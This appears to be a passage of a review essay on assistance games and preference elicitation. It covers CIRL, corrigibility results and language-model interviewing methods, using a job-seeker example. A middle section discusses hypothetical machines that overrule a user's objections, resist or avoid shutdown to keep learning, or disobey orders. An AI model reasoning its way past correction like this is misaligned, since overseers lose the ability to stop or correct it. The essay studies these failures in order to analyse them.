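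| *P*<sub>0</sub> | The probabilities of the starting states and parameters, known to both players | 60%, 30% and 10% for the three wants |
| *γ* | A discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | A better job this month is worth more than the same job next year |

At the start, chance picks a state and a *θ*, and the human sees both while the robot sees only the state. At every step, each player observes the state, chooses an action and sees what the other did. Both receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises

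$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nothing in the rules mentions either.

In most games with private information, a player has to remember everything that has happened, because any past move might bear on what the other player knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot in CIRL needs to remember only the present state and its current probabilities for *θ*. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each move, the coordinator gives the human an instruction for every possible *θ* ("if you want money, say this; if you want recognition, say that") and gives the robot a single action. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP, the model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty that Boutilier used, and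 its only hidden part is *θ*. In a POMDP, the probabilities of the hidden states summarize everything useful in the past, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. If two different conversations leave Ana's assistant in the same situation with the same probabilities, it should make the same next move after either one.

A doctor who takes over a patient at a shift change could likewise work from the patient's present condition and a differential diagnosis with a probability for each disease, but only if the list of diseases is complete. A sensible handover note therefore includes the findings as well as the conclusions. Suppose Ana mentions that she dreads Monday meetings, and an assistant that is considering only money and recognition records the remark as a small change in those two probabilities. If it later thinks of her manager, it can't recover her remark from the probabilities.

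### Paperclips and staples

A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrates the person's role in the game. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth *θ* and each staple 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of *θ* equally likely.

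Say the human's *θ* is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she thought only about her own move, she would make two paperclips. A robot that expects her to think that way will infer that *θ* is between 0.5 and 1, take the average, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips. If she instead makes one of each, the robot will infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each.

| Human makes | Her items are worth | Robot makes | Its items are worth | Total |
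|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 90 × 0.52 = 46.8 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 0.52 + 0.48 = 1 | 50 of each | 26 + 24 = 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own move but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Making two paperclips is worth 92*θ* in total and making one of each is worth 51, so she should make two paperclips only if *θ* is above 51/92, or about 0.55. By the same reasoning, she should make two staples only if *θ* is below 41/92, or about 0.45. Between those values, making one of each is the best message.

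The same thing happened in a larger test, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to find its own way to the valuable squares. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after routes planned to teach it than after routes planned only to collect reward. The reward-only routes went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others.

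Patients also shape their stories for the listener, as when a patient mentions jaw pain to a doctor but not to a friend. But the person in the example knows that her *θ* is 0.52, and her message is useful only because she knows it.

### What the model gets right

An assistance game has two merits by clinical standards. The robot keeps a probability for every hypothesis, so an early favourite doesn't rule out the others. The robot also needs no separate rule about when to ask, because asking a question is one of its actions, and the best strategy includes it when the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking.

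Training on people's ratings lacks these incentives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a chatbot for a single reply that people rate highly. A clarifying question may well get a lower rating than a confident answer. Raters can also be fooled, so the method can reward a model for merely seeming helpful. In an assistance game, the reward depends on how well the assistant serves what the person actually wants, whether or not anyone notices.

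The model also gives a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies a robot that is uncertain about a person's utility, and finds that this uncertainty can make it worthwhile for the robot to let the person switch it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's assistant has drafted a resignation letter. It estimates a 60% chance that sending the letter is right for her, which would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that it is a mistake, which would be worth −20. Sending the letter at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and deleting it is worth 0. If the assistant shows Ana the letter and she always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she decides wrongly one time in ten, it is still 4.6.

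### What the game assumes

These merits rest on assumptions that both clinics and conversations can break.

| Assumption | What breaks it in the clinic | What breaks it with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The person observes *θ* | The patient feels the headache but doesn't know the disease | She hasn't worked out that her manager is the problem |
| *θ* stays the same | A second illness begins during treatment | Her interests change while she is looking |
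| *Θ* contains the truth | Arteritis isn't on the doctor's list | Her manager isn't on the assistant's list |
| The robot's model of the person is right | The patient plays down a pain, and the doctor takes it for a mild one | She says "money" because it sounds respectable, and the assistant takes her at her word |

The human in an assistance game is far better informed than a patient. A patient with giant cell arteritis can report that chewing hurts, but she can't choose her words to point the doctor to the disease, because she has never heard of it. If Ana doesn't know why she is unhappy, her answers are symptoms too, and the assistant shouldn't read them as if she knew the reason and were trying to convey it.

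*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes the more basic objection that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. If Ana has never weighed salary against a pleasant team, the game still assumes a fixed rate of exchange between them, and the assistant will become steadily more confident in its estimate of a rate that doesn't exist. The error may be small for a narrow task such as ranking five vacancies, for the reasons *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives.

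The best pair of strategies also depends on both players agreeing on them before the game begins, but nobody tells Ana how the assistant will interpret her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such prior agreement clearly infeasible in reality.

Some errors in a robot's model of a person do no harm. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders, uses them to estimate what the person values, and then decides whether to obey. One version of the robot picks the values that make the orders so far most probable. It takes the same actions even if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. The same misjudgment can change the actions of a robot that follows the theoretically optimal policy.

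Leaving something out of *Θ* is more serious. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose lists of what the person might care about either lacked relevant items or included irrelevant ones. Robots with incomplete lists obeyed less than they should have, and robots with irrelevant extra items obeyed more. In some cases, a robot with an incomplete list did worse than one that followed every order.

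Ana's case shows why. Suppose the assistant scores plans only by pay and job title, and assumes that she likes more of each. Applying elsewhere would raise her pay, a promotion would raise her title, and a transfer would change neither, so no weighting of the two makes the transfer best. If Ana says "arrange a transfer", the assistant can only treat the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot will never carry out an order like this, even if it is the first one it receives. An assistant that lacks the right hypothesis about what someone wants can therefore disobey a plain instruction as well as draw a wrong inference.

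The version of the robot that picks the most probable values should nearly always obey the first order it receives, because some set of values can easily explain a single order. If it disobeys that order, its list of possible values is probably missing something. Milli and colleagues use this as a test and have the robot default to obedience if it fails. Doctors get the same warning when a finding fits no diagnosis on the differential.

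### When a confident machine stops deferring

A robot that learns what a person wants from their orders obeys less as it learns. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot ended up following only the orders that were best for the person. This is an improvement if its beliefs about what the person wants are right, because it no longer carries out mistaken orders. But it is dangerous if the robot is confident in beliefs that are wrong.

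In the resignation letter example, suppose that after a long conversation the assistant is 99% sure that sending the letter is right, but expects Ana to decide wrongly one time in ten. Sending it without asking is worth 9.7, while showing it to her first is worth only 8.9. If Ana happens to see the draft and says "don't send that", the assistant's confidence falls to about 92% by Bayes' rule. Sending the letter is still worth 7.5, so the assistant would overrule her. If she objects again, and the assistant treats the second objection as independent of the first, its confidence falls to 55% and it doesn't send the letter.

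An assistant with no hypothesis under which the letter is a mistake would never stop, because it would interpret each objection as another slip. Enough evidence can correct a strong but wrong belief, but it can't supply a hypothesis the assistant lacks.

*Problem of fully updated deference* generalises this into an objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. Its example is a machine that is unsure which of three utility functions is right, where no outcome is close to best for all three. The machine also believes that people tend to pursue the right one. If it starts to optimise the first and its programmers try to switch it off, it should conclude that the first is wrong. It would then have to guess between the other two, with an even chance of being right. If people left to themselves would achieve, say, 60% of what is possible, being switched off is better than guessing.

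But the machine does better if it stays on, learns from people which of the two is right, and then pursues that one more effectively than they could. If it expects to learn enough, it has an incentive to resist being switched off now. Uncertainty gives the machine an incentive to get information from people, but once it has that information, or expects to get it, it has no further incentive to defer to them.

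Whether that is harmful depends on what the machine ends up believing people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that explains the dispute, illustrates the harmful case with a machine that is certain people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, then carries on. The question was a good one given the machine's beliefs, but like the question about Ana's house and pension, it didn't address the real uncertainty.

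Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the CIRL paper and founded a research centre at Berkeley that works on assistance games, replied in the same post. He argued that a machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its starting probabilities had ruled out the truth, which a designer should never allow. He added that a small error would be tolerable, because if the machine's utility function gave people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. A machine that isn't sure what people will decide also still has a reason to announce its plan and let them stop it.

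Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of this approach, answered that a machine that is still uncertain will stop investigating when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, and then act on the average of its remaining beliefs. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from what they value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question in the dispute is whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

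Yudkowsky's stopping point is the value-of-information rule from Ana's earlier example, where the assistant left out her manager, applied the rule correctly, and stopped too soon. So sound reasoning over a short list of motives can lead to premature closure. Russell is right that this happens only if the list is already wrong. But in his point about small errors, he measures the size of an error by its effect on the person, and leaving out one motive can look like a small omission and still have a large effect. His first reply leaves it entirely to the designer to think of everything the person might want or find a prior broad enough to cover it.

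In one game from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a programming error gives the machine a 10% chance of counting certain losses as gains. In the worst case, which occurs 5% of the time, the faulty machine takes an action that makes the person lose 50, when the most they can win is 2. The person therefore loses on average, whatever they do. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that it will do better by ignoring it. The earlier theorems about deference don't cover this case, because they assume that the machine updates correctly from a correct model.

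If the machine must shut down when told to, whatever it believes, the game becomes worth playing, with an average gain of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid situations where someone could press the button, it does, and the losses return. Rewarding it for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey also tried making it indifferent to being shut down, but whether this worked depended on whether avoiding the button left it slightly worse or slightly better off. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can check than on an entire set of probabilities being right.

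*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a similar argument. It proves that, across a broad class of problems, no machine that maximises a single total reward can meet all five of the usual requirements for accepting correction. It proposes several separate rewards, ranked by priority, so that the task reward counts only after the machine has met the safety requirements. Similarly, a surgeon must stop when a competent patient withdraws consent, however sure the surgeon is that the patient wants the operation. This rule doesn't depend on the surgeon's diagnosis of the patient's preferences, so it protects the patient when that diagnosis is wrong.

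### Reading an answer as a message

A machine can also fail to take correction because it misunderstands why people say what they say. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways a robot can interpret a person. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the goal. A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic, meaning that she chooses her actions partly to inform the robot.

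In their kitchen example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toast, and only the salad needs spinach. At one point the person does nothing. The literal robot learns too little from this and the meal goes wrong. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. With four possible recipes and a simulated person who made few mistakes, the pragmatic approach produced the right meal 97% of the time and the literal one 46%. When the person acted much more randomly, the figures fell to 29% and 24%, because her actions gave little evidence of what she wanted.

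*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of 25%.

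If the person places her block at the side, the robot reasons that anyone who wanted the first shape would have done that, while someone who wanted the second would have done it half the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4$$

The robot still favours the second shape, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person places her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, with the same result. She cannot prevent this mistake if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape.

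A pragmatic robot immediately infers which shape the person wants. If she had wanted the second shape, she would have placed her block on top, because that would have left no doubt. She placed it at the side, so the robot concludes that she wants the first shape.

The literal robot looks like a doctor who is anchoring, because it keeps its favourite hypothesis despite evidence against it. But it gives that evidence exactly the weight that its model of the person calls for, so *w* would be 1 in the earlier formula for anchoring. Making it give more weight to late evidence would be the wrong remedy, because the mistake is in its model of why people act as they do. A test that only counts how often an assistant keeps its first hypothesis couldn't distinguish this mistake from anchoring.

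Conversation offers many chances for pragmatic reading. If Ana says, "I'd take slightly less for the right team," her remark is literally consistent with all three wants. But people who are happy with their team seldom mention it when discussing salary. A doctor who wonders why a patient mentioned her father's stroke is reasoning in a similar way.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result, but only in games where every goal has its own signal and sending it has no downside for the person. The proof also assumes a fully rational person. Even then, the two sides may settle on different codes. Fisac and colleagues describe a person with a red and a blue button who wants a red or a blue object. Pressing the red button for the blue object would work if both sides expected it. A pragmatic assistant would also read too much into Ana's mention of her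 team if she made it only to fill a silence.

### Learning to play

Finding the best strategies is hard even when all the assumptions hold. With ten possible wants, ten things Ana can say and ten things the assistant can do in reply, there are 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of simple strategies. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In their version, the game has many rounds. In each, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward.

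In the long run, a pair that uses these methods earns on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, unless a conjecture that most computer scientists believe turns out to be false. Individual games may go much better than the guarantee.

The person's preferences may change from round to round, which relaxes one of CIRL's assumptions. But the sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits if the preferences can depend on earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore does not cover constructed preferences, at least those that the assistant's questions help to form.

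The assistant also sees the reward after every round. This is often unrealistic, because a misdiagnosed preference tends to go unnoticed. An assistant that helps someone choose music gets many rounds and quick reactions, but Ana may change jobs once in five years and never learn what a transfer would have been like.

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The player has a house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

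A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates inference from action, as a doctor separates diagnosis from treatment. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the player will do next. A search program then uses both predictions to plan.

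AssistanceZero needs a model of the player to train with. Models that played to maximise their score built much faster than people and predicted their moves badly. Models that only imitated recordings of people predicted moves well but built too slowly. Training with a combination of the two produced the best assistants. With such a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and saved the player about four actions.

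The researchers then tested the assistants on real players. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper.

| Helper | Average rating for helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
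| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It inferred its mistake from the correction, whereas an assistant that only followed instructions would have needed the player to point out every block.

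This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals. But the players in the training recordings saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the game, and the study gave each participant a specific house to build. The participants knew their goal, and it did not change. Each house also came from the same collection as the training houses, although the assistant had not seen that particular one. Ana has no such blueprint, so the experiment leaves out the parts of preference elicitation that are hardest with her.

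Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could train chatbots. Messages would be the moves in the game, a language model would play a user with a hidden task, and a second model would judge whether the conversation had accomplished it. A chatbot trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because it would earn its reward at the end of the conversation. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) had already applied the framework to a language model in *Assistance with Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-3 on examples to answer clear questions directly and ask for clarification of vague ones. Its answers were more accurate than those of a version that couldn't ask. However, it learned when to ask by imitation, without calculating what the user's answer would be worth.

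### Letting the list of goals grow

Ma and colleagues try to remove the assumptions that fit conversation worst. They point out that CIRL has a single, unchanging goal drawn from a set fixed in advance. In their example, a person asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a cake, and nobody could have listed all the possibilities at the start. The request becomes a vanilla cake for 12, then a dairy-free one after the assistant asks a question, and later includes particular brands.

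An open-universe assistance game replaces the single parameter *θ* with a set of goals that can appear, change or drop out at each step. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. Exact calculation is impossible because a goal can be any sentence. Ma and colleagues instead approximate it with language models, in a method called GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), and don't claim that the results are optimal.

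After each round of dialogue, GOOD goes through these steps:

1. A language model reads the latest exchange and proposes new sets of goals or revises old ones. It may include goals that the user has only hinted at.
2. It removes sets that have become unlikely or irrelevant, including goals the assistant has already achieved.
3. It ranks the remaining sets by how likely they are, given the conversation.
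4. An action module receives the likely sets and the conversation, and decides whether to act or to keep talking. It also sees which sets are still doubtful, so that it can ask about them.

The simpler version asks a language model to pick the most likely set. The other holds a tournament. The model compares two sets at a time, and the winner gets two points for a win while the loser gets two points for a loss. If the sets are equally likely, both get a win, and if they are equally unlikely, both get a loss. With *α* points for wins and *β* for losses, a set's score is

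$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

A set that beats three rivals and loses to one has six points for wins and two for losses, so its score is 0.75. GOOD treats a set as likely if its score is high enough and the estimated uncertainty in the score is low enough.

This score isn't the probability that the user has those goals. The scores of rival sets don't have to add up to one, and a set can score higher just because the model has generated more weak rivals to compare it with. More comparisons also make the score look more certain, but they give no better grounds for a decision, because the user has said nothing new.

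GOOD has an advantage over the standard game when the elicitor has left something out. If Ana mentions her manager in her fifth message, GOOD can add a new hypothesis and compare it with the old ones using the whole conversation, including her remark about Mondays. The standard game can't do this because its list of hypotheses is fixed. But GOOD doesn't estimate how its own questions change what the user wants, even though Ma and colleagues cite Slovic's work on constructed preferences as a reason for their approach.

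They tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of coding task, with language models playing users described in written profiles. They compared it with two simpler assistants that kept no list of goals, one with the full conversation and the other with only a summary. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat both on the finished task, at a slightly higher cost per round. The differences were larger for the robot and for coding than for groceries, where many baskets would satisfy the same user.

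"At least one version" is a generous standard, because a method with several versions has several chances to win. Language models also did the scoring, although in a small check their ratings of the assistants' actions and shopping baskets agreed closely with people's. GOOD's large lead on interpretability means little, because the scoring penalised any system that didn't display its goals.

Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking step separately, and this test gave the most informative result for the comparison with diagnosis. They used 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. In one version, the candidates were four rewordings of every option, so the right answer was always among them. In the other, a language model generated ten candidates from the question alone.

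| Method | Right answer among the candidates | Model had to generate the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing candidates in pairs | 100% | 33.3% |
| Asking a model for the most likely candidate | 58.9% to 63.3% | 32.2% to 34.4% |
| Asking a model for probabilities | 55.6% to 61.1% | 26.7% to 33.3% |
| Answering directly from the full question | – | 36.7% |
| Answering directly from a summary | – | 33.3% |

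The ranking method made a large difference when the right answer was on the list and almost none when it might not be. This suggests that forming hypotheses is a bigger obstacle than weighing them. The research on medical experts supports this, since their advantage over students lay in better hypotheses. An assistant that listed the right motive only a third of the time would gain little from better questions.

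The test is too small to measure the problem precisely. With 30 questions, a score of 33% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%, and running the same questions three times doesn't narrow that range much. The gap from 100% is too wide to be chance, but the questions came from a multiple-choice dataset, not from conversations about what people want, and some may have been hard to answer without the options. The results also don't show how often the right answer was among the ten candidates but wasn't chosen, and how often it never appeared. A tester could find out by counting how many of the generated lists contain it. A tester could check Ana's assistant the same way, by giving it the opening messages of people whose reasons for changing jobs are already known and counting how often each person's reason appears on its list.

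## Language models that interview people about their preferences

Before an assistant can ask Ana about her manager, it has to consider that the manager might be the problem. Language models may be good at thinking of such possibilities because their training text includes many accounts of why people left their jobs. They can also ask questions in ordinary English and interpret a rambling reply.

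*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. People usually tell a machine what they want by labeling examples or writing a prompt, and both methods rely on them to cover everything that matters. With GATE, a language model asks a question, adds the answer to the transcript and uses the transcript to choose its next question. After the interview, the model predicts the person's decisions on new cases. It can ask questions in three ways.

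| Way of asking | What the model produces | A version for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Generated examples | An invented case to accept or reject | "Would you apply for this? Team leader, 10% more pay, same office" |
| Yes-or-no questions | A general question | "Do you want more responsibility?" |
| Open-ended questions | Any question that invites a free answer | "What would have to change for you to stay?" |

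Li and colleagues also tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself, became incoherent, or focused on the latest reply and lost track of the task. The last failure is the opposite of anchoring because it gives too much weight to late information.

In the test of GATE, 388 people each spent up to five minutes on one method and one task. GPT-4 asked the questions and, depending on the task, predicted which of 16 articles the person would like, in which of 28 situations they would accept stealing a loaf of bread, or which of 54 email addresses they considered valid. A method scored well if GPT-4 quickly came to give a high probability to the person's actual answers.

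Open-ended questions worked better than written prompts on the tasks about articles and email addresses, and about as well on the moral task, which concerned stealing bread. On the article task, they also worked better than two methods that used labelled examples. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt. Each combination of task and method had only 20 to 30 participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference on the moral task.

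For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with written prompts than with no information. This may be noise, but the 2023 preprint of the paper gives another possible reason. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An example can expose a mistake in a general statement, so an elicitor should probably use both. If Ana says she would take any job with better pay, the assistant could show her one where she would still report to her current manager.

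### Calculating which question to ask

GATE keeps no explicit record of what the model is unsure about. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPEN, a system that keeps such a record.

1. A language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. A program generates many imaginary users, each with a weight for every feature.
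3. It compares options that have two features each and finds the pair whose answer should reveal most about the weights.
4. The language model turns that pair into a question with two sample articles.
5. The program favours the imaginary users who would probably have made the same choice, and generates new ones like them.
6. It uses the current set of imaginary users to predict the person's choices between real articles.

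The fifth step needs the probability that a given user would choose option *a* over option *b*. Let *u* be the sum of the user's weights for the features an option has. Then

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_a - u_b)}}$$

Suppose Ana must choose between two jobs with better pay, one with a better title and the other with a different manager. One imaginary user gives the manager a weight of 1.5 and the title a weight of 0.5, so that user would choose the job with the different manager 73% of the time. Another has those weights reversed and would choose it 27% of the time. If Ana chooses that job, the odds that she matches the first imaginary user rather than the second increase by a factor of 2.7.

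In a study with about 40 people per method, OPEN's pairs worked better than pairs a language model chose without the calculation, but open-ended questions from a language model did far better than either. The format of the question seems to have mattered more than choosing the optimal question, perhaps because people who answer freely can mention something that nobody put on the list.

OPEN also depends heavily on the language model's initial ranking. It lets the weight of the top feature vary at least ten times as much as that of the bottom one. If Ana cares most about a low-ranked feature, OPEN starts out assigning that possibility almost no probability, and it will seldom ask about the feature because it calculates that her answer would add little information.

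GUIDE, which Tiwari and colleagues presented in September 2026, extends OPEN. Its discovery phase looks for dimensions that matter to the user, and its calibration phase then works out how much each one matters. During calibration, it can offer a choice between two options, ask which of two dimensions matters more, or ask about a firm rule, such as never exceeding a certain risk. It also accepts free text. A language model scores each statement against every current dimension and notes any idea that fits none. GUIDE may then propose a new dimension and return to discovery.

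It chooses the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about how the user would rank the available options, with some adjustments. This is closer to value of information than OPEN's rule, because a fact about Ana scores nothing if it leaves the ranking of jobs unchanged. It can still waste a question on whether a job ranks eighth or ninth.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on simulated investors choosing among 75 portfolios. The table gives the average regret of the recommendations.

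| Method | After one turn | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 |
| OPEN | 0.678 | More than ten times GUIDE's |
| PEBOL, another Bayesian method | 0.651 | More than ten times GUIDE's |

Much of GUIDE's early lead came from information it had before the conversation. It took its starting probabilities from a national survey of investors, and versions without the survey or the discovery phase began above 0.44. GUIDE also ran on a stronger language model than OPEN and PEBOL, so comparing it with its own cut-down versions is fairer than comparing it with them. Plain language models came closer to matching GUIDE, which reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for two of the five investors and did about as well for the other three.

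### Training on questions that worked

Another approach is to train a model on examples of good questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used only simulated conversations. One model played a persona, such as the owner of a small bistro who enjoys art and music. A second model, the questioner, was given a request, such as which wine goes with steak, but not the persona. A third model was given both the request and the persona and wrote an ideal answer.

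For each persona and request, the questioner held ten conversations of up to three turns. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, trained the questioner on it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the trained model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of requests. When they trained it on questions alone, it got worse at answering, so they trained it on answers too.

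This is like rewarding a medical student for taking whichever patient history led to the textbook diagnosis. The student learns what to ask, but only as well as the textbook describes real patients. Here the textbook was GPT-4's idea of what would suit a person described in a short persona.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues produced training questions by working backwards from a finished profile. Their example profile describes a film fan who likes action, adventure and silly humour, admires Steven Spielberg and has little interest in animated musicals. A language model arranges these facts from general to specific and writes a question for each. The program then deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. A second model learns to reverse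 this process by asking for the next missing fact in a partly empty profile.

The trained model asks funnel questions, which go from broad to narrow. It tends to ask about genre and decade first, then directors and visual style, then details such as special effects. In conversations of up to ten questions, training raised the overlap in wording between the reconstructed and true profiles from 0.40 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

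Doctors also start broad, but they mainly move from open questions to closed ones, so the patient can bring up something specific in the first minute. A funnel arranged by topic could delay the most useful question. In the headache case, that was a very specific question about pain on chewing. In an interview about jobs, "Who do you report to?" might likewise come late or not at all.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues addressed the limit on questions in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026). They broke detailed descriptions of photographs into separate facts, hid up to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant could question a simulated user before writing its own description, and was rewarded according to the share of hidden facts that this description recovered.

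| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Training made almost no difference when the assistant couldn't ask questions, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version on impatient simulated users, who might stop answering at any point. The researchers expected this version to ask the most valuable questions first, but it did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones.

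They point out that the value of a question depends on what the image is for. If someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the wood of the table matters more if the picture will advertise furniture. But the reward counts every hidden fact equally, so the assistant gets no extra reward for asking about the purpose. For Ana, this would be like weighting her commute and her manager equally.

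### Starting without any history

Cold-start personalization means adapting to a person whose earlier choices are unknown. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask what to do about a headache. One is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen, while the other has a race tomorrow and wants to take it.

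A task like this may have 20 to 30 dimensions, including safety, urgency, technical detail and tone, but each person cares about only two to four of them. If three of 25 dimensions matter to someone, five questions chosen at random will miss all three about half the time.

*PrefDisco* tests whether language models can find the dimensions that matter. It combines problems from ten existing tests, in subjects from mathematics to social reasoning, with 100 invented personas. Each persona has a few hidden preferences for each problem, mostly about how to explain the answer. The model answers under three conditions: without knowing anything about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the full list of preferences. Another model judges how well each answer fits them. The score for asking is

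$$100 \times \frac{\text{fit after asking} - \text{fit of generic answer}}{\text{fit with full list} - \text{fit of generic answer}}$$

A score of 100 means that asking worked as well as having the full list, and a negative score means that the generic answer was better.

The test covered 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, with 210 combinations of model and problem set. In 61 of these, or 29%, the average score was negative. Bose and colleagues describe this as 29% of elicitation attempts, but an average doesn't show how many individual conversations went wrong. The best combination scored about 40, so even there the model gained less than half of what the full list would have given it.

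The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more questions generally did better. But when the researchers fixed the number at two, four or eight, asking more questions made the answers fit the user better on social reasoning and worse on mathematics and science. Asking too few questions therefore can't fully explain the poor fit. It seems to be partly because models changed aspects of their answers that had already suited the user.

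Adapting answers to a person's preferences also made the answers less accurate. The models got 65.2% of problems right with generic answers, 61.8% when given the full list of preferences, and 60.1% after asking about preferences. Most of the drop occurred even when the models asked no questions, so it came mainly from fitting the answers to the preferences.

Bose and colleagues' method, Pep, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences predict others. It then asks a new user five questions, choosing each to reveal as much as possible about what kind of person the user is, and infers the rest of the profile from the answers. In one example, if the user wants a casual tone, Pep next asks about humour; if the user rejects a casual tone, it asks about formal definitions.

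They tested Pep on four of the problem sets in *PrefDisco*, using the same kind of score.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language model prompted to ask questions | 25 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 69 |
| Everyone gets the average profile, with no questions | 76 |
| Pep | 81 |

The third row, which gives everybody what people want on average, is a reason to read the other rows cautiously. This approach beat a model trained to interview users, and Pep's five questions added only about five points. The prompted model did badly partly because, unlike the other three, it had no data about other users. In the earlier study, Swiss partners who had been married for decades had little advantage over a stranger who knew the majority view, and five questions also seem to add little to knowing what most people want.

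Choosing the questions well mattered even less. Pep closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the true one when it chose its questions, and 21% when it asked about dimensions at random. Without the learned correlations, it barely improved on the average profile no matter how many questions it asked.

Inferring preferences from correlations is reasonable, and doctors do something similar when one symptom makes them expect another. But it can fail people with unusual combinations of preferences. If most people who ask for better pay also want a better title, the assistant may wrongly infer that Ana wants one. The test would reveal little about such cases, because Bose and colleagues left out any preference that three or fewer users shared.

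### Hypotheses, late answers and stopping

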